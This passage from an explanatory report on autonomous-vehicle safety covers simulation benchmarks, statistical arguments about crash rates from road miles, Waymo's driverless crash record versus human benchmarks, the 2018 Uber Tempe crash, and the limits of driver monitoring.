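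The scenarios fell into 35 groups by type of conflict, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's path. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both totals in each group, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts. Good results with turning cars therefore couldn't make up for bad results with pedestrians. The software passed, but the paper doesn't give the scores. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo still uses this kind of test as one of its twelve release criteria, with minimum scores that differ between groups.

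A scenario doesn't help distinguish good drivers from bad ones if every driver would pass it or none could. The team therefore sped up and slowed down NIEON's responses and checked whether its failure rate changed in each group of scenarios. They added scenarios to the groups where the rate barely changed.

Even so, a score can be hard to interpret. One release braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian than its predecessor, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The more cautious release had more simulated collisions. Its score against NIEON was only slightly worse, because its earlier braking also changed when NIEON began to respond. The benchmark in these tests depends partly on the software being tested, and someone still has to look at the individual cases.

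Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), now dated, simulated real fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. It compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, by putting each in the place of the driver who had to respond. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and removed 84% of the serious injury risk, while the software avoided 75% and removed 93%. The crash percentages would fit a set of just 16, with NIEON avoiding ten and the software twelve, so the difference may be only two crashes. However, the comparison left out cases in which the software avoided the conflict without an urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down early for a turning car. Including them would have favoured the software.

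Collision-avoidance testing covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and only when the car's own equipment is working. A Waymo that drives between cones into an empty closed lane would pass all of these tests, so the company needs other tests to detect that kind of error.

The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they happen, so the scores can't be read as crash rates. The average depends on the mix of cases, such as the share of driving in heavy rain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that scores 94% on one tester's mix of cats and dogs and 86% on another's, while its accuracy on Germany's actual mix is 90.7%.

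### Making rare crashes common

A developer can estimate a crash rate by simulating each situation as often as it occurs in real traffic and counting the crashes. If each run has probability *p* of a crash, then *n* runs produce about *np* crashes, and the standard error is roughly 1/√(*np*) of the estimate. A 10% standard error therefore requires about 100 crashes. When *p* is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, nearly all of them uneventful.

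*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate by weighting each run by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the altered simulation. Suppose that crashes now occur once in 100 runs and that the weights are nearly constant, so that each crash counts as about 1/10,000 of a crash. Then 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is still one in a million with a standard error of about 10%, but the developer needs only a ten-thousandth of the runs.

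The reduction in runs depends on those near-constant weights. Suppose half of the real risk comes from drivers cutting in and half from ladders falling off trucks, but the engineers have made only the cut-ins more common. In 10,000 runs, there is about a 0.5% chance of seeing a ladder crash. The estimate will almost always be about half the true risk, with a small standard error. If a ladder crash does occur, its weight will be close to 1, and that one run will raise the estimate to about 100 times the true value. A few very large weights are the usual sign of this problem, but the engineers may never see one.

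Deciding which events to make more common is hard when a dozen vehicles interact for a minute. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to find the moments when a dangerous move would matter. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Ordinary training failed because so few moments have anything to do with a crash, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding its software computer-generated traffic. The method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary traffic would have.

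An accelerated test still depends on an accurate model of traffic. If people in the model cut in half as often as they really do, the test will produce the wrong crash rate, however fast it runs. Some of the same researchers worked on this problem in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). They trained simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic until the simulation reproduced everyday driving, crash rates and crash types.

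More recent work uses language models to look for failures. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one model propose scenarios and a second criticise them. Their system then ran the scenarios in simulation and used the results to choose what to try next. They tested it on robots rather than cars, and it found more hazards than the baseline methods. A developer could use such a search to find faults, but not to estimate how often crashes will happen, because that requires weighting each scenario by its likelihood in real life, which nobody knows.

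### Checking the simulator

The most direct check is to run the same software through the same event on a track and in simulation. Kusano and colleagues did this with about 70 scenarios before each new driverless service, using soft mannequins that the car could safely hit. They required at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be at least as far along the road as the real one at each moment, which would mean it had not braked any better.

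These requirements favour caution, but they are loose. If the real car hits the mannequin in scenarios A and B while the simulated car hits it in C, D and E, the simulator meets the collision requirement even though it missed both real collisions. Comparing results one scenario at a time would expose the error. The method also works only with targets that are safe to hit, so it provides little evidence about high-speed crashes between vehicles.

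A simulator can pause while the software computes, but a real car keeps moving. Waymo therefore adds a delay for each part of the software, equal to the time within which that part finishes in 95% of cases on the road. When the team repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores usually varied by no more than 1.5%, which shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate.

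To check simulated sensor data, engineers can take a recorded stretch of road, generate a simulated version of it, and compare how far away the software first detects each object in the two versions. A simulation that looks realistic to a person may still lack something the software relies on, such as the way wet asphalt scatters a laser beam. Kusano and colleagues found that the whole system's performance depended heavily on realistic sensor data. World models make the check harder because they can generate scenes for which no lidar recording exists, such as a car driving towards a tornado. Developers can measure accuracy only in scenes they have recorded and must then argue that it carries over to the others.

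A simulator's models of other road users need their own check. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of a published driver model on 3,279 real lane changes. The researchers fitted the model to each lane change and then put it in the same situation. In 41.7% of cases it crashed or left the road, although the human driver had done neither. In the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. The researchers were studying models that help a car predict what nearby drivers will do, but a simulator that used such models for its traffic would have the same problem.

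Approval authorities now have to judge this evidence too. According to a session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the 2026 UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. The guidance covers confirmatory tests and includes a framework for assessing whether a simulation is credible. Earlier UN guidelines divided credibility into five properties: what the simulator can do, how closely it matches real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the system and operational design domain (ODD) being assessed. A simulator may therefore be credible for dry motorways but not for snow, and a manufacturer that widens the ODD has to show again that its simulator is credible.

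### When good scores mislead

An accurate simulator can't test a situation that nobody has put into it. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, all from drives in which a safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't thought of. The team added the missing cases. If road events with no matching scenario don't become rarer as the miles accumulate, the scenario library is still far from complete.

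Unrealistic simulated drivers can bias the results in either direction. If they always brake to let the car in, pushy software will look safe. If they constantly cut in, the developer may make the software so timid that it blocks real traffic. A mismatch between ordinary driving statistics in simulation and on the road is a sign of this problem. For example, with the same software on the same roads, the simulated fleet might brake hard twice per thousand miles while the real fleet does so six times.

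The third risk is tuning to the test. Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios to compare one release with the next, and its engineers can use the same set to try out individual changes during development. After many rounds, the software may have improved on those scenarios without improving much at driving. The developer can detect this by testing the software on newly recorded events of the same types. If it fails 1% of the familiar scenarios and 5% of the new ones, the familiar score overstates its performance. Keeping some scenarios hidden from the engineers gives an earlier warning, but only until they study those scenarios and fix the failures.

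## What road miles can show: test drives, disengagements and crash rates

Driving on real roads exposes a car to events that no engineer thought to simulate, at their natural frequency. A developer could therefore measure the car's crash rate by driving it and compare that with the human rate, but serious crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous number of miles.

### The arithmetic of rare crashes

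In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than *F*, the developer needs a clean run so long that a vehicle failing at rate *F* would manage it only 5% of the time:

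(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*). For a tiny *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0, so

*n* ≈ 3.0 / *F*

To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a developer would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A developer can use the same statistical bound for error-free stretches of road when setting operating limits.

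The 275 million miles assumes that no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the 3.0 becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death shows only that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers. According to RAND's results, showing that it is better takes far longer.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
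|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The miles needed depend heavily on the size of the improvement. If the vehicle were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. A very large improvement would take far fewer miles to detect.

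Test drives are more useful for measuring the rate of minor crashes, which happen often enough to count. Schwall and colleagues judged that Waymo's 6.1 million miles with test drivers could reveal moderate-to-large differences in the rate of low-severity events, but they did not claim the same for severe ones.

### Why the proof can't come before launch

A company will have launched its driverless service before its cars have driven 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had still driven slightly less than that.

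Miles with a safety driver measure the software and the driver together, so they can't substitute for driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers did. That is weak evidence about the software, since the safety drivers prevented some crashes. Fortune (2016) reported that by April 2016, Google's test drivers had stopped its cars from causing an accident 13 times, while the company had counted just over a dozen actual accidents. Including the prevented accidents would have roughly doubled the total. Simulating what would have happened without the driver's intervention can help, but the evidence then depends on the simulator.

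Software updates weaken the record further. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a developer that updates its software every few weeks never tests the same system for long. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk". For an insurer, Waymo's mid-2023 software and its mid-2024 software were different risks.

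Imagine a developer with 200 million miles free of fatal crashes on its old software and 20 million on the new release. How strong a claim it can make depends on how much the old miles count:

- If they count in full, the upper bound on the death rate is 3.0 divided by 220 million, or about 1.4 per 100 million miles.
- If each old mile counts as half a mile, the bound is 2.5.
- If the old miles count for nothing, it is 15, which is about 14 times RAND's human rate.

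The crash data can't show how much weight miles driven on an old software release should get when judging a new one. They should count in full if only the voice for passenger announcements changed, but a new planner might make most of them irrelevant. The developer has to justify the weight it chooses based on what it changed and on tests comparing the two releases, mostly in simulation.

### What disengagements counted

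While most self-driving cars still had safety drivers, the best-known public statistic was California's count of disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving during a test. The state required companies to report a disengagement when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the driver to take over at once. Each company filed a yearly list of its disengagements, with their causes and the number of miles it had tested. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements to rank the companies.

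Baidu reported the lowest disengagement rate in the filings for 2019, with 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Six events are too few to support that ranking. A count of 6 is compatible with a true average of 2.2 to 13.1 over the same distance, so Baidu's true rate could have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000.

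More miles would not have made the companies' disengagement counts comparable, because each company decided for itself whether "safe operation" had required the driver to take over. One company might count every time a nervous driver grabbed the wheel, while another might count only the cases where engineers later concluded that the car would have done something dangerous.

Companies that tested on easy routes also reported better numbers. Suppose two companies run identical software that needs a disengagement every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. If the first drives 90% of its test miles in the suburbs, it will report a disengagement about every 6,900 miles. If the second drives 90% of its test miles downtown, it will report one about every 1,100 miles and look six times worse, though it is probably learning more. A company could also improve its number by telling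 safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which makes testing more dangerous.

Disengagement counts also become unavailable when they would matter most, because a car with no driver has nobody to take over. While drafting the rules it adopted in 2026, California's DMV proposed replacing the yearly count with more frequent reports of system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, along with miles driven. Those events depend less on how readily a safety driver takes over, but they still depend on the route, so a fair comparison would need the miles broken down by type of road.

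### Waymo's driverless record

Crashes in driverless service are better evidence, because no safety driver is there to prevent them. The crash figures on Waymo's Safety Impact hub cover 271.3 million *rider-only miles* (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with a *human benchmark*, the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

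Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so 3 actually happened. The same calculation works for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
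| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The 95% is based on a count of only 3, so it needs a range. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.62 and 8.8. (With an average of 8.8, chance would produce 3 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.) Compared with 58, those limits correspond to a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

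The count of 3 could still rise. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

The percentage has also risen over the year, from 92% over 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94% over 220 million in a June update (Waymo, 2026). The June figures again imply 3 serious crashes, against 50 expected, so the latest rise comes from another 50 million miles with no new serious crash on the list. It doesn't necessarily mean the software is getting safer. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes over that distance, which is encouraging, but police reports from the latest quarter are the most likely to be missing.

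Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. More than half of the 58 expected crashes are in San Francisco. For Atlanta, the hub shows a 100% reduction, based on roughly two expected crashes and none observed. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no crashes there about 15% of the time.

Waymo's size helps with the problem of changing software. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a release needs about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this takes about three and a half weeks. A developer with a large fleet can therefore check a new release's record on serious injuries fairly quickly, but a developer with 50 cars can't.

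### Why deaths are still too rare to judge

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides the best count of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Waymo's areas. From 2021 to 2024, human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whereas RAND counted deaths nationwide, including those on freeways.

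At 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo could therefore have had at most one fatal crash and still shown a lower rate at the usual 5% threshold. Even with none, it could claim with 95% confidence only that its rate was no more than half the human rate.

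Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because of this lack of miles, though it includes them in the serious-injury total. Deaths may also have fallen by 95%, since a robotaxi doesn't drink and is designed to keep to the speed limit. But a rare software failure at high speed could kill people without also causing many lesser injuries, and three serious crashes are too few to rule that out.

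### The same crashes counted in other ways

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, sets out the hub's method and covers 56.7 million miles. It calculates human crash rates from police records and state mileage data, and sorts both human and Waymo crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The hub's newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against 404 expected, a 96% reduction. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

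The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. A liability claim is a demand for money from the driver, so it is closer to a measure of fault, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. The first study covered 3.8 million miles. In the second, Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. After adjusting for zip code, Waymo's claim rate was 88% lower than human drivers' for property damage and 92% lower for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

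If two injury claims represent a 92% reduction, about 25 would have been expected. By the same Poisson reasoning as before, the reduction could be from 71% to 99%. Injury claims can arrive long after a crash, so a recent record tends to look better than it will once all the claims are in.

Teoh and colleagues started from the crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the three researchers read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all operators, they answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes they kept. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human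 rate.

They also separated two kinds of rear-end crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that second result is compatible with no difference. This probably explains the hub's weak result for rear-end crashes, because driving carefully does little to prevent being hit from behind.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the companies' written accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The main comparison started with 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving every company that had filed reports, and then narrowed these to driverless cars. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times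 the human share, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

This method can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same shares. The result for turning crashes also depends on how well the language model recognised them, which can't be checked directly from the federal data. The comparison does add some support from companies other than Waymo. With Waymo left out, the rear-end figure was 14 per 100, although so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 45.

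### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo employees wrote much of this research, and the company has an interest in the result. It has published the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that anyone can redo the calculation. The IIHS study better addresses the concern about bias, because researchers outside Waymo conducted it using a different method. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". But IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage and crash accounts written by the companies, and those accounts may bias the results. Using the written accounts, Jang's language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the damage showed that it was. Deaths, airbag deployments and police-confirmed injuries deserve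 more weight because they are harder to obscure in a written account.

People also fail to report many crashes. A federal study estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to account for this. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. People probably leave some of those unreported too, while Waymo has to report all of its own, so these comparisons if anything understate its advantage.

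The choice of area can matter more than either of these. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% below the human one, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Their IIHS benchmark covered the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the crowded city itself. Waymo's hub instead weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS benchmark and 6.71 in Waymo's, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes.

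Waymo's approach seems fairer here, because a mile in downtown San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a suburb. But much of the city's 90% reduction in injury crashes depends on adjusting for location. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco record with IIHS's regional rate, with the correction for unreported crashes, gives a reduction of about 64%. This is a rough check, because the two sources cover different years. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but Waymo still has fewer injury crashes when compared with a benchmark that is probably too harsh.

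Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles is a simpler mistake that can distort the benchmark by almost a factor of two. Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first makes the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

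The human average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep, so beating it may seem like a low bar. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. As a rough estimate, if alcohol were a factor in the same share of serious-injury crashes, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark from 58 expected crashes to about 34. Waymo's 3 would still be 91% lower. Comparison with a simulated attentive driver, such as NIEON, is a stricter test, but it covers only the conflicts that engineers choose to simulate.

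A vehicle that crashes less often than any of these drivers isn't necessarily safe enough. Teoh and colleagues make this point about their own results, and Waymo uses its safety case, rather than such comparisons, to argue that its vehicles are safe enough.

The objection about freeways is stronger. The hub's human benchmark covers only surface streets; Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The IIHS study also excludes freeways. So the 95% reduction Waymo cited after California's freeway ban can't show whether driverless freeway driving is safe.

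Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because many of them are empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimated the size of this effect for driverless cars in general. In the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of the human cases and 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That is a real benefit to the public, but it doesn't show better driving. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's result.

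Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for the time of day, because the mileage data it uses for human drivers are yearly averages. This may work against Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when people crash more often, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash if they drove at the same hours.

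### Companies that don't publish their miles

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same level of automation and on many of the same streets. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile there than Waymo's, though the comparison is based on only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo. Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

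Comparisons like that are rarely possible, because American companies must report their crashes to federal regulators but not their miles. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. They counted 53 crashes for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, but whether that is a good record depends on how far its cars had driven.

Tesla is the most disputed case. Its Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. By mid-January 2026, reporters had counted 14 crashes in federal filings. They extrapolated from a mileage figure Tesla had given investors to estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, or between 10 and 29 allowing for chance.

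Most crashes in these filings are too minor for anyone to call the police, so comparing that number with police-reported human crashes would be wrong. A fairer comparison is with Waymo's filings, with minor crashes included. IIHS's sample has 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. At that rate, Tesla would have had about 6 crashes in 800,000 miles, and the probability of 14 or more would be only about 0.3%. Regulators had also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage just before Tesla's service began, so the true gap may be wider.

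This suggests that Tesla's early service crashed more often than Waymo's, even with an employee on board, but the evidence is thin. The mileage is extrapolated, all of Tesla's miles were in one city, and Tesla was then withholding its written accounts of the crashes, so outsiders couldn't tell how many were its cars' fault. Tesla could answer most of these doubts by publishing its miles by city and month, along with the employee's role in each trip. IIHS wants regulators to require something close to this of every company.

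## Handing control back to a human driver

Developers may rely on a person to take over in one of two roles. A *supervisor*, such as a level 2 driver or a test driver, has to notice the system's mistakes. A *fallback user* in a level 3 car may look away until a takeover request comes.

The supervisor has to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happens, while the fallback user has to switch from watching a film to driving in a few seconds. Someone could be good at one and bad at the other, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

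### Why supervisors stop watching

A poor level 2 system keeps the driver busy with constant corrections, while a good one leaves the driver so little to do that supervision lapses. Slides from the International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2021), present this as a dilemma for level 2. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 systems, also warns that drivers supervise a better system less as they come to trust it, and may even mistake it for full automation. Psychologists call this lapse in supervision *automation complacency*.

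When drivers pay less attention because the software has improved, they can cancel much of the safety gain, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver catches 99.9% of them. Over a million miles, the car makes 10,000 mistakes and the driver misses 10. The next version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 95%. Over the same distance, the car makes 100 mistakes and the driver misses 5. The software makes 99% fewer mistakes, but the car is only twice as safe. If the driver caught fewer than 90%, the car would be more dangerous than it was with the older software.

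Google ran into this problem in 2013, when it let employees try a freeway driving system that they were supposed to supervise. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras in the cars had recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. The company gave up on handing control back to its customers and worked on level 4 instead, but it and its competitors still needed test drivers.

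### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), with one operator behind the wheel. This account follows the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

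The system had been driving for 19 minutes on a route it had completed once that evening. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the object as a bicycle | Looking down |
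| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Begins to slow the car and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

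Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard unnecessarily. The delay suppressed emergency braking while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph.

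Uber also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those features on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the only protection. She had looked down repeatedly during the drive, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it, which was too late. The car's radar first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 57 metres to stop. It was dark, so a person might not have seen Herzberg from that far away, but the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably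 have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made its operators less likely to pay attention. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the remaining operator had to log events on a screen as well as watch the road. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

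The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and failure to deal with their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

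The board's account seems more useful to a developer than the court's. A company that runs hundreds of cars for thousands of hours will eventually have an operator looking down at the wrong moment, even if a different operator might have been watching that night. Uber treated the operator as a reason to remove two protections that didn't depend on anyone's attention, the Volvo's automatic braking and its own software's immediate braking. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored them in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and dropped its software's one-second delay.

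### Does driver monitoring work?

A car can monitor its driver in two main ways. Sensors in the steering wheel detect a hand or a slight turning force, and a camera tracks where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly strong warnings and may eventually stop. Regulation No. 171 requires level 2 systems to do this by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both.

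Drivers can easily satisfy the weaker monitoring systems. IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 level 2 systems in March 2024 and found 11 of them poor. Only one, from Lexus, was rated acceptable. In a separate IIHS study that year, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Fewer of the warnings escalated as the weeks passed, because the drivers were learning how long they had before a warning escalated. They would touch the wheel and then go back to what they had been doing.

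Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add stronger warnings to Autopilot. Within months, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, because cars that had it were still crashing.

A good camera makes it harder to cheat, but even a driver who is watching the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the test car did not react. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this either. Many of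 the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object.

With 76 people, the true proportion could be from about 19% to 39%, and it would surely differ for another car or obstacle. But the result is a serious problem for any safety argument that relies on where the driver is looking. Regulation No. 171 itself says that monitoring systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning a driver who is looking at the road but not thinking about it.

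The disagreement is now about whether monitoring is good enough to let people take their hands off the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, thinks it isn't. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* criticises rules for hands-off level 2 systems whose main safeguard is that the driver stays "visually engaged". It calls passive supervision a task for which people are "notoriously ill-suited". The case for such systems is that they keep a safe distance and a legal speed more consistently than people do, as ITU points out, so they could prevent more crashes than complacency causes. That is possible, but a manufacturer would need crash data to show it, because a driver-monitoring score can't.

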